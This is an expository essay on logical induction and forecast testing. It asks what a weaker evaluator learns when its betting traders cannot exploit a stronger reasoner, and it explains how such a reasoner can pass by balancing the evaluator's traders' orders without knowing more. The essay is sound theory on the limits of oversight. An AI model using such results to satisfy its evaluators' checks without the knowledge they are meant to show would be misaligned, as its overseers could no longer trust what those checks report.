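# What a weaker evaluator learns when its traders cannot exploit a stronger reasoner

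## What does it mean that a class of traders cannot exploit a reasoner?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each probability as a price at which the reasoner must buy and sell bets. A reasoner counts as good if no betting program of a certain kind can make unlimited profit from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

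Such a standard is of interest to an evaluator, meaning a person or system that has to judge a reasoner stronger than itself. An evaluator with little computing power often cannot compare a strong reasoner's probabilities with the right answers, because it does not have those answers yet. It can still run betting programs against the probabilities and wait for some of the answers to arrive. How much it learns this way depends on exactly what "no program can exploit the reasoner" means. That definition grew out of a gap in ordinary probability theory.

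### Uncertainty about logical facts

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an observer who knows what program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss the observer missed, the observer can't work it out by reasoning and has to look at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the observer already has all the necessary information and only needs to do the calculation. This second kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty.

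Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists axioms for sentences that give every logical truth a probability of 1 and make the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up. So if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, because the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability that B holds without A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An implication with a true conclusion is itself true, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the axioms must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires the probability that it is a 7 to be 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would naturally give a probability of about 10 per cent, which violates the axioms in both cases.

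Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) opens with an example of its practical absurdity. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* discusses a problem from the history of science. Astronomers knew about the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion long before Einstein's theory of gravitation, yet the theory still gained support from it. A promising explanation is that scientists had discovered the logical connection between the theory and the old observation. A logically omniscient scientist would already have known that connection, so Eells thought it desirable to find weaker axioms.

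Garrabrant and colleagues point out that letting a reasoner violate the rule about implications until it has proved the implication in question leaves the hard problem unsolved, which is how to choose a probability before the proof. To address this, they kept the betting interpretation of probability but limited who may bet.

### Prices, shares and settlement

In Garrabrant and colleagues' model, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day. This is the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and anyone may buy shares from the reasoner or sell shares to it at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone filling in a large spreadsheet, one column a day. They insist on written numbers so that the spreadsheet records only what the reasoner already knows that day, and not what it could work out with further computation.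 For example, most people shown a long row of ones joined by plus signs would have to count them before saying whether the sum is even.

The shares also need a settlement process, which decides them by revealing answers over time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their version the deductive process. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before, so the process never withdraws an answer. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. They also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. A good reasoner should assign high prices to provable sentences well before their proofs appear.

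On any given day the settlement process leaves many outcomes open. Garrabrant and colleagues represent an outcome by a "world", an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is still open on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". This test is deliberately weak, since a limited reasoner cannot see at once which outcomes mathematics rules out. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 stays open until the settlement process has produced enough to exclude it, because the form of the two sentences does not show that they conflict.

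### What a trader may do

A trader is a program that takes the day number and produces a trading strategy, a rule for turning the prices published so far into an order to buy and sell shares. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the order is to buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved statement about prime numbers, at 0.98. The order costs 2.47. Once the settlement process confirms that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth 4. The trader is then ahead by 1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false, or by 0.53 if it is true, because the trader then owes 1 on the share it sold.

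A trader can sometimes profit without knowing any answers. Suppose a reasoner prices sentence A at 0.60 and its negation at 0.50. A trader that sells one share of each receives 1.10. Exactly one of the shares will pay out, so the trader owes 1.00 and keeps 0.10 whether or not A is true. The prices are inconsistent because they sum to more than 1, and the trader can detect this with one addition, without understanding A or judging whether it is true.

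The strategy may depend on every price up to and including the current day's. In the original paper, a trader builds it from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and a restricted form of division. For example, a strategy might subtract the price of B on day 7 from the price of A on day 6 and buy that many shares of A, or none if the difference is negative. If those prices are 0.20 and 0.50, it buys 0.30 shares.

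This access to prices matters a great deal when the reasoner is stronger than the trader, because the trader can draw on the reasoner's stated beliefs as well as its own knowledge. The limit on a trader's computing time applies to writing down the strategy. The prices are put in afterwards, so the trader does not have to compute them. Suppose the reasoner has done an enormous calculation to set the price of A. A trader that could never repeat the calculation can still use its result, for example by betting on B whenever the prices of A and B stand in a relation that has lost the reasoner money before.

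The one restriction on how a trader may respond to prices is that its orders must change continuously with them, so a small change in a price can produce only a small change in the order. This restriction is needed because some sentences are about the market itself. One such sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 0.50. At any price below 0.50 the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced, and at 0.50 or above it is false and they are overpriced. A trader that could buy below 0.50 and sell otherwise would therefore have a profitable order at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the known method of building an inexploitable reasoner depends on finding such prices. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as finite precision, meaning that the trader sees the prices but not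 their last decimal places.

The trader in the example of A and its negation can easily meet this condition. Let g be the amount by which the two prices together exceed 1. The trader sells g shares of each sentence, or buys −g shares of each when g is negative. Its sure profit for the day is then g². With prices of 0.60 and 0.50, it sells a tenth of a share of each and makes 0.01. This is less than the bolder trader made, but it never loses money, whatever the prices are.

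### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's cash and shares on day n have a value in each world not yet ruled out by that day. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of these values, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. This means the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit, so a profit on one day is not enough.

The cautious trader just described cannot lose anything, and its total earnings after n days are the sum of the squared gaps on those days. If the reasoner leaves the prices at 0.60 and 0.50 forever, the total grows by 0.01 a day without limit, so the trader exploits the reasoner. If the reasoner corrects the prices after a thousand days, the total stays at 10, so the trader does not exploit the reasoner. A reasoner that no such trader exploits may misprice A and its negation for a long time, but the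 gap between the sum of their prices and 1 has to shrink towards zero.

In that example the gain needs no settlement, because every world in play makes exactly one of the two sentences true. Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, in which the gain depends on settlement. A reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the settlement process outputs the sentence on some day t, all the shares are worthless in some worlds in play, so the trader could lose as much as t/2. From day t on, every share is worth 1, and the trader gains 0.50 a day. Its possible loss is bounded and its gain is not, so this trader also exploits the reasoner. Shares in sentences that the process never decides still count toward a trader's possible gains and losses. If a trader buys a share a day in a conjecture that stays open, its possible loss therefore grows along with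 its possible gain, and luck with such bets does not count as exploitation.

A reasoner's prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, relative to a given settlement process, if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits them. A trader runs in polynomial time if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is a computable logical inductor for every settlement process, but their program is far too slow for practical use.

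### The Dutch book and its weakening

The idea of testing beliefs by betting dates back at least to the 1930s, when Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend the axioms of probability. A Dutch book is a set of trades that makes money however the questions turn out. For example, selling A at 0.60 and its negation at 0.50 gains 0.10 whether or not A is true. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that a person whose degrees of belief violate the axioms will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, and that a rational person should not.

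Taken strictly, the Dutch book argument again requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with the observation that a bookie can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose a reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 0.10, and a bookie has computed the digit and knows it is not a 7. The bookie sells the reasoner a share and keeps the 0.10 in every logically possible case. By de Finetti's standard, the reasoner is irrational merely because it did not do a long calculation. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker constraint, in the hope that a reasoner who is approximately safe from Dutch books would reason approximately well.

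The criterion is a constraint of this kind. It replaces the bookie who may know anything with a program that has limited time, and it tolerates any profit that eventually stops growing. A bookie who has privately calculated the digit is also no longer certain to gain, because worlds in which the digit is a 7 still count as possible until the settlement process excludes them. It is fair to ask whether so weak a constraint still counts as a standard of rationality. The main argument in its favour is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues listed properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and showed that any computable reasoner that meets the criterion has ten of them, including calibration. They conceded that some of these properties hold only in the limit, or with errors that vanish slowly, and that readers may disagree about how well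 the reasoner has then achieved them.

### What the evaluator chooses

The definition does not depend on polynomial time. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial. In the longer paper, they remark that a stricter limit, such as computing time proportional to n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. If traders were limited to linear time, the same construction would work, but some of the properties proved for polynomial-time traders would be lost.

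The settlement process can vary too. It can enumerate theorems of set theory instead of arithmetic, and the sentences need not be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the bits of a webcam image, which the process reveals as the pictures come in. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests sentences about the behaviour of another program. An agent that can read an unfamiliar program's code may need to estimate how likely the program is to cooperate before it has a proof either way, and prices can provide that estimate.

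In general, then, the guarantee is relative to a class of traders and a settlement process: no trader in that class exploits the reasoner, given that process. When the evaluator is weaker than the reasoner, the evaluator's own limits determine both. It can test the reasoner only with traders it can run, and it can settle only questions whose answers it can obtain and check. Suppose an evaluator can run traders whose work grows with the square of n, and has a proof checker that handles proofs of up to n characters on day n. The most it can hope to establish is that no quadratic-time trader exploits the reasoner relative to that checker. This guarantee stays the same even if the reasoner can do far more than the traders or the checker.

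Enlarging the trader class strengthens the guarantee, because a reasoner that no trader in a large class can exploit is also safe from every trader in any smaller class inside it. The converse fails. Suppose that deciding the nth sentence in some sequence takes time proportional to n³, that half of the sentences are true, and that no quadratic-time program can tell which. If a reasoner prices them all at 0.50, quadratic-time traders cannot exploit those prices. A cubic-time trader can, by deciding each sentence, buying the true ones and selling the false ones, provided it limits its open bets while it waits for settlement.

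No such simple ordering holds for the settlement process. When a process reveals more answers, fewer worlds remain possible. This may remove the outcomes in which a trader could lose without limit, so that a trader who was only gambling now counts as exploiting the reasoner. It may also remove the outcomes in which the trader could gain without limit, and then a trader who exploited the reasoner before no longer does. A guarantee under a process that reveals more answers therefore does not automatically include the guarantee under one that reveals fewer.

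Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a general account of good reasoning under limited deduction, so they chose a large class of traders and a complete settlement process. The weak evaluator instead applies the criterion to a reasoner whose workings it may not understand, using a class of traders that it did not choose for their quality. If no trader in this class exploits the reasoner, the evaluator still does not know whether the reasoner knows far more than all the traders together or only just enough to deny them a profit.

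## Can a reasoner pass without knowing more than the traders?

A reasoner can pass without knowing more than the traders, and the proof that inexploitable prices exist shows how. Garrabrant and colleagues built their logical inductor out of the traders. Each day the program works out what the traders would order at different prices, then publishes prices at which those orders earn almost nothing. It makes no separate estimate of which sentences are true.

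### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker. Budgeter caps a trader's losses at a budget b. If on some earlier day the trader's holdings were worth −b or less in a world that the settlement process had left open at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. Otherwise it shrinks the day's order just enough to keep the trader within its budget in every world still open. Suppose a trader with a budget of 5 is down by 3 in some open world and places an order that could lose another 4 there. It can lose only 2 more in that world, so Budgeter halves the order. A trader that would never have lost as much as b trades exactly as before. An exploiting trader has bounded losses by definition, so some whole-number budget leaves its orders unchanged.

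TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. It needs a list of every polynomial-time trader, but no general method can decide whether a given program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead list pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and a program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then places no order that day. The kth trader on the list joins on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and adds up the weighted orders. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than 2. If any trader on the list exploits the reasoner, the firm does too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

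MarketMaker therefore has to deal with only one trader, the firm. It takes the firm's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which the resulting order cannot gain appreciably in any world. This is easy when there is only one sentence to price. Because orders must change continuously with the price, the firm either buys at every price, sells at every price, or has a price at which it does neither. MarketMaker uses that last price if it exists. If the firm always buys, MarketMaker sets the price at 1, the most a share can be worth, and if the firm always sells, it sets the price at 0.

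With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so MarketMaker can't set the prices one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous rule sending each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point unchanged. Here a point is a list of prices between 0 and 1, one for each sentence the firm trades. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. At prices the rule leaves unchanged, the firm buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, and neither kind of trade makes money in any world.

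The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but gives no way of finding them, and they may not be rational numbers. MarketMaker goes through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm's order for day n gains at most 1/2ⁿ in every world. These gains never add up to more than 1. The firm therefore does not exploit the reasoner, and so no trader on its list does.

The algorithm can still lose a good deal to a single trader. The firm's total gain is at least the weighted gain of any one copy, minus 2, and it never exceeds 1. For the copy of the tenth trader with a budget of 5, the weight is 1/32,768, so these bounds allow a profit of about 98,000. The criterion permits this because the profit is finite.

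MarketMaker never uses the settlement process, because it sets prices that limit the firm's gains in every world, including those the process has ruled out. Settled answers affect the prices only through Budgeter and through any proofs the traders find themselves. Suppose a trader keeps selling shares in a theorem that the settlement process has already confirmed. The trader loses money in every world that remains open, until its budget runs out and Budgeter stops its orders. The traders who were buying those shares then have one less opponent, so MarketMaker has to set a higher price to stop them from gaining.

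The algorithm has to run the traders to get the orders it balances. On day n it runs n programs. The list includes traders whose running time grows as every power of n, so the algorithm's own running time eventually outgrows any fixed power. Searching for prices takes even more computation. To check one candidate list of prices, MarketMaker has to compute the firm's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences traded, and thirty sentences have over a billion assignments. The algorithm therefore needs more computing power than any single trader in the class. A reasoner that is stronger than its evaluator may well have that power, especially if the evaluator runs a few thousand traders rather than every polynomial-time trader.

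### A market with two traders

A constructed example with one sentence and two traders shows how traders' orders set prices. Trader A holds 3 units of money and orders 3(0.7 − p) shares at price p, where a negative order is a sale. Trader B holds 1 unit and orders 0.4 − p shares. Together they order 2.5 − 4p shares, which is zero when p is 0.625. At that price A buys 0.225 shares and B sells 0.225. If the sentence proves true, each share gains 0.375, so about 0.084 passes from B to A. If it proves false, about 0.141 passes from A to B.

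The price-setter only solved an equation, using no knowledge of the sentence, and it ends up holding no shares. The price is the average of 0.7 and 0.4, weighted by the money behind each. But the price does improve with experience. If each trader's orders stay proportional to its money, then after a true sentence A holds about 3.08 and B about 0.92, and the next sentence of the same kind gets a price of 0.631. If 70 per cent of such sentences are true, money keeps moving from B to A on average, and the price approaches 0.7, the better trader's probability, without the price-setter judging any sentence. The logical induction algorithm works less smoothly than this, because Budgeter shrinks an order only when the trader might otherwise overspend.

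Inexploitable prices can always be written as the prices of a market like this, however the reasoner arrived at them. The market consists of all the traders in the class, with budgets as before, and one more trader, M. Each day, M places the exact opposite of the other traders' combined order at the published prices. The orders cancel, so the published prices are the prices of this market. M loses whatever the others gain, so it would eventually run out of money if the prices were exploitable. If the prices are inexploitable, the others' gains have an upper bound, and M can trade forever on a finite budget.

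An inexploitable reasoner need not simulate a market, because M may represent a great deal of knowledge. If a reasoner has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π and sets its prices accordingly, M is the trader that bets on the result. In the logical induction algorithm, M does almost nothing, because the firm's orders are already close to zero, except for bets at prices near 0 or 1. In both cases, the evaluator's traders do not make unlimited profit.

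### Forecasters who pass in ignorance

Statisticians and economists faced the same difficulty in testing weather forecasters. One popular standard is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains only on odd days. One forecasts 100 per cent on odd days and 0 per cent on even days. The other forecasts 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

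A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can choose her forecasts partly at random so that she is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra published this result in 1998 and return to it in their survey *Calibration* (2011). Their proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Nature picks the weather, she could announce each day's chance of rain, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Her expected calibration score, which measures the squared gaps between forecasts and frequencies, would then be at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem, she therefore also has a single randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every strategy Nature might use.

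Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to a very wide class of tests. In Foster and Vohra's account, his theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will pass with probability at least 1 − ε. For every such test, there is a randomised forecasting method that also passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the sequence of weather. Foster and Vohra suggest that the deeper reason is that Nature gains nothing by randomising, because a lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. If Nature had a randomised strategy against which no forecaster could pass, a forecaster who learned of it could announce its probabilities, and the test would have to pass her.

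The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, but keeping the test secret does little to help the tester, because the forecaster can prepare for a weighted mixture of tests. TradingFirm is such a mixture, so a reasoner that uses it does not need to know which traders the evaluator will run, as long as it can list a class that contains them.

Better scoring does not remove the difficulty either. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, separates the two forecasters in the rain example, giving 0 to the perfect one and 1/4 to the other. Foster and Vohra accept that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but deny that a score can validate a single forecaster, because the tester does not know the best achievable score. For example, a Brier score of 1/4 is very poor if the date determines whether it rains, but nobody can expect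 to beat it if rain is as random as a fair coin toss.

There are some ways round the theorem. Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass. It can fail a forecaster on a definite day but never has to confirm that she has passed, and it also uses the forecasts she would have made if the weather had turned out differently. It can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster. If the tester sees only the forecasts actually made, the impossibility returns, and traders in logical induction are in much the same position because they see only published prices. Knowing something about Nature in advance may not help. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that, with finite data, an uninformed expert can still pass even when the tester knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023)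 replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines when informed forecasters would accept a contract that uninformed ones refuse.

### Defensive forecasting

The method in this literature most similar to the logical induction algorithm is defensive forecasting. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) analyses a game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality, in which Skeptic plays the part of the trader. Each day Skeptic announces a continuous rule S, where S(p) is the size of his bet if the forecast is p. Forecaster then chooses p, Reality reveals an outcome y of 1 or 0, and Skeptic's money changes by S(p)(y − p). Forecaster does best to choose a p at which S(p) is zero. If S is positive everywhere he chooses 1, and if it is negative everywhere he chooses 0. Skeptic's money then never grows, and the proof assumes nothing about Reality. This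 is the single-sentence case of MarketMaker, and it takes little compute. Vovk and colleagues found the forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects the method with Levin's tests of randomness from 1976.

How good the forecasts are depends on what Skeptic checks. If Skeptic checks only whether the forecasts are too low on average, Forecaster can announce 1 every day. If Skeptic checks the average error in both directions, Forecaster can announce 1 whenever the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 whenever they add up to less. The total error then never exceeds 1, so Forecaster passes, even though it announces certainty every day based only on past errors.

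A more demanding Skeptic produces more useful forecasts. Vovk and colleagues let Skeptic bet separately on forecasts of roughly equal size, which amounts to a test of calibration, and ran the resulting forecaster on 1,000 random bits. Its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the next probability from the share of ones so far. They then fed it 1,000 zeros, followed by 1,000 ones. It lowered its forecasts fairly quickly after the first change and raised them after the second, with a pause at around 0.5. They had not built any knowledge of these changes into the forecaster, which responded because Skeptic's bets would otherwise have made money. They also point out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful background information, such as today's air pressure when forecasting rain. If Skeptic's bets depend on that information, the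 forecasts must reflect it.

Defensive forecasting relies on the same continuity condition as logical induction. Dawid showed that no fixed forecasting rule can stay calibrated if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. In that case, defensive forecasts facing continuous bets settle towards 0.5, where an observer who reads them with finite precision cannot detect the error. Random forecasts can also avoid the problem, but they need fine distinctions too. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), a general result of this type by Vovk and Shafer holds only if the forecasts become more precise without limit.

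### When the forecaster has limited computing power

None of these results limits how long the ignorant forecaster may compute. In Foster and Vohra's proof for 10 days and 11 possible forecasts, she has 11¹⁰²³ forecasting rules to choose from, a number with more than a thousand digits, though other proofs need fewer. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found that a test can defeat her when her computing power is limited. An earlier version, Fortnow and Vohra (2006), gives two quite different ways to do this.

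The test can be made somewhat more complex than the forecaster. The tester runs the forecaster's program and builds a sequence of outcomes, choosing at each step an outcome the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. After 20 steps, the program has given the whole sequence a probability of less than one in a million. The test fails a forecaster only if this sequence occurs and she had given it a probability below some small ε. Someone who knows the true probabilities has less than an ε chance of failing, but the program used to build the sequence fails whenever the sequence occurs.

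The other way is to use a simple test whose questions are hard to answer but easy to check. Suppose the outcomes spell out a large number, followed by a list of its possible prime factors. The tester can check the list quickly by multiplying the factors and testing whether they are prime. If the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster who, having seen the number, gave that list a probability below ε. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must therefore give a probability of at least ε to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing about 1/ε lists at random from her forecasts. Fortnow and Vohra think a fast factoring method is unlikely to exist, and many commercial encryption schemes depend on there being none. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a simple test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving PSPACE problems, which are those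 a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms.

This is reassuring for a tester whose forecasters are weak. But when the reasoner has more computing power than its evaluator, the evaluator loses much of the benefit. It can't use a test more complex than the reasoner, because it would have to run the reasoner's program and do further work. It can use the factoring test, but that defeats only reasoners that can't factor. A reasoner that can factor passes without knowing anything about how Nature chooses the numbers. Its pass is good evidence that it can factor, which may be worth knowing, but a weather forecaster could pass and still know nothing about rain. Foster and Vohra similarly conclude that if a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, one should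 be sceptical of the forecasts.

Traders are also at a disadvantage compared with the factoring test, because they have to bet before the factors are revealed, while the test is applied afterwards, when the factors are easy to check. Suppose a reasoner that can't factor prices the hard-to-predict binary digits of the factors at 0.50. It will fail the factoring test, but a trader could profit from these prices only by predicting the digits, which in effect means factoring the number. Vovk and colleagues cite a theorem by Ville that converts any statistical test into a betting strategy, but the theorem doesn't limit how much computation the strategy needs. So an evaluator that can check answers but not find them may learn more from scoring the reasoner once the answers are known than from watching its traders' profits.

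### What the reasoner takes from the traders

A stronger reasoner can thus pass the evaluator's test by running the evaluator's traders and balancing their orders. It learns from the traders as it does this. If a trader has a method that would make unlimited profit at limited risk, the reasoner must move its prices until the method stops being profitable, and the prices then include whatever was useful in the method. Suppose one trader is good at recognising true sentences about prime numbers and another at recognising programs that eventually stop. The prices will come to reflect both skills, although neither trader has both. The reasoner may therefore know more than any single trader while knowing only what the traders know collectively.

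How much that is worth depends on the traders. If they can check only the average error, the reasoner can satisfy them with forecasts as crude as the ones and zeros in Vovk and colleagues' example. If they know a lot, the prices will be good, but an evaluator with enough compute for the search could have had equally good prices without the reasoner by running the same algorithm on its own traders.

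## How accurate must a reasoner be if the traders cannot profit?

If the traders cannot exploit a reasoner, then on questions that are answered promptly it must, in the long run, be at least about as accurate as every forecasting method the traders can run. This is true however the reasoner arrived at its prices. It follows from a short calculation that turns a more accurate forecast into a profitable order.

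### From a better forecast to a profit

Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence at p and a trader forecasts f. The outcome y is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The trader buys f − p shares, or sells p − f shares if f is below p. Each share costs p and pays y, so the trader earns (f − p)(y − p).

The squared error of the reasoner's price is (y − p)², and that of the rival forecast is (y − f)². The difference between them is the reasoner's excess squared error. Expanding the squares gives

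(y − p)² − (y − f)² = 2(f − p)(y − p) − (f − p)².

The trader's profit is therefore half the sum of the excess squared error and (f − p)². Since (f − p)² is never negative, the trader earns at least half the reasoner's excess error. If f stays more accurate than p by some fixed average amount, the trader's profit grows without limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices every question in a sequence at 0.50, the trader forecasts 0.80, and 80 per cent of the sentences are true. The trader buys 0.30 shares each time. It gains 0.15 on a true sentence and loses 0.15 on a false one, so its expected profit is 0.09 per question. The expected squared error is 0.25 for the reasoner and 0.16 for the trader, an excess of 0.09. Adding the square of the 0.30 gap between forecast and price to this excess, then halving the sum, also gives 0.09, the expected profit.

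The rival forecast may depend on the reasoner's own price p, as long as the forecast changes continuously with p. For example, if the reasoner's prices for sentences about prime numbers are usually 0.05 too low, a trader might use p + 0.05 as its forecast. To meet the floor, the reasoner must be at least as accurate as any forecast a trader can make alone and any correction a trader can find to the reasoner's prices.

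### Keeping the losses bounded

A growing profit counts as exploitation only if the trader's possible losses stay bounded. A trader that always buys f − p shares may not meet this condition, because its forecasts could do badly for a long time before they do well. It can meet the condition by betting in proportion to its wealth. Suppose the trader starts with 1 unit of money and buys (f − p)/10 shares for each unit it has. It can never lose more than a tenth of its money on one question, so it never loses more than the 1 unit it started with.

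The trader's wealth still grows if its forecasts are better than the reasoner's. Each question multiplies that wealth by 1 + g/10, where g is (f − p)(y − p). Since the logarithm of 1 + x is at least x − x² when x is between −½ and ½, adding up the logarithms and using the formula for profit shows that the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least one twentieth of the reasoner's total excess squared error. In the example with prices of 0.50, if 800 of the first 1,000 sentences are true, the trader turns 1 unit into about 7,200.

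So if the total excess error grows without limit, however slowly, the trader exploits the reasoner. An inexploitable reasoner's total excess error against each rival forecast in the class must stay below some constant, so its average excess error per question cannot stay above zero by any fixed amount. The constant may be large and may differ for each rival.

A related rule, which gamblers call Kelly betting, is to stake the share of wealth that maximises long-run growth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in which everyone bets this way. As in the earlier market with two traders, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the participants' beliefs. Used as a forecast, the price never scores much worse than the best participant when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.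 They also show that a trader who stakes only a fraction of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the trader's and the market's.

### Profit from an inaccurate forecast

A trader can also profit systematically with a model that predicts less accurately than the market, as Hubáček and Šír (2020) prove in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. They train the model to make errors unrelated to the market's, so that it picks up biases in the prices.

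Under the profit formula, a trader can make money even when it is less accurate than the reasoner. Suppose the reasoner's price is 0.50, the trader's forecast is 0.90, and 60 per cent of the sentences are true. The trader's expected squared error is 0.33, and the reasoner's is 0.25. But the trader buys 0.40 shares, each worth 0.10 more than it cost on average, and so makes an average of 0.04 per question. It profits because it is right that the price is too low, even though it overestimates by how much.

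Such a profit still shows that a better forecast exists. In this example, moving the price a quarter of the way towards the trader's forecast gives 0.60, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. If a trader makes an average profit of α on questions with the same price, and the average square of its order is s, then some rescaled version of its order gives a forecast whose expected squared error is at least α²/s lower than the price's. Here that is 0.04²/0.16, or 0.01. So if the traders can rescale their forecasts in this way, requiring the reasoner to leave them no profitable orders is the same as requiring it to leave them no better forecasts.

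### Calibration on every recognisable set

The same demand appears in another form in research on fair prediction. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed multicalibration, a stronger condition than calibration that requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Their aim was for a prediction to mean the same thing for every group in a population.

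Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) define multicalibration formally in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*. Applied to prices, the definition uses a collection of sets of questions. For a set S, let s(x) be 1 if question x belongs to S and 0 if it does not, and let y be the question's outcome. The prices are multicalibrated with error ε if, for every set in the collection and every price v, the average of s(x)(y − v) over the questions with price v is between −ε and ε. In practice, the requirement excludes prices that occur too rarely to test.

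This average is also the profit of a trader who buys one share of each question in S whenever the price is v. Suppose a reasoner prices 1,000 questions at 0.30. Of the 500 about prime numbers, 250 are true, and of the 500 about whether programs stop, 50 are true. The prices are perfectly calibrated, since 300 of the 1,000 questions are true. But a trader who buys one share of each question about primes pays 150 and receives 250, so the average in the definition is 100/1,000, or 0.10. If the sets are the recognisable ones, meaning those that some trader can pick out before the answers are known, multicalibration requires that no such trader makes a profit.

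This works only if the traders can see the prices. Otherwise, they could test only whether prices are right on average in each set, a weaker condition known as multiaccuracy. Dwork, Lee and colleagues show the difference with a population of fair coins in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023). A predictor that assigns probability 0 to half the coins and 1 to the other half is right on average over the whole population. A trader who sees the prices can buy at 0, sell at 1, and gain 0.50 per coin on average.

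### When the floor is high

How accurate a multicalibrated reasoner must be depends on which sets the traders recognise, and adding more sets need not help. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that even with very many randomly chosen sets, a reasoner can give every question the same price, equal to the overall frequency of truth, and still be approximately multicalibrated. They found that multicalibration forces the best possible predictions exactly when, for every group of questions within which the true chances differ, at least one of the available forecasting rules does better on that group than the best constant forecast.

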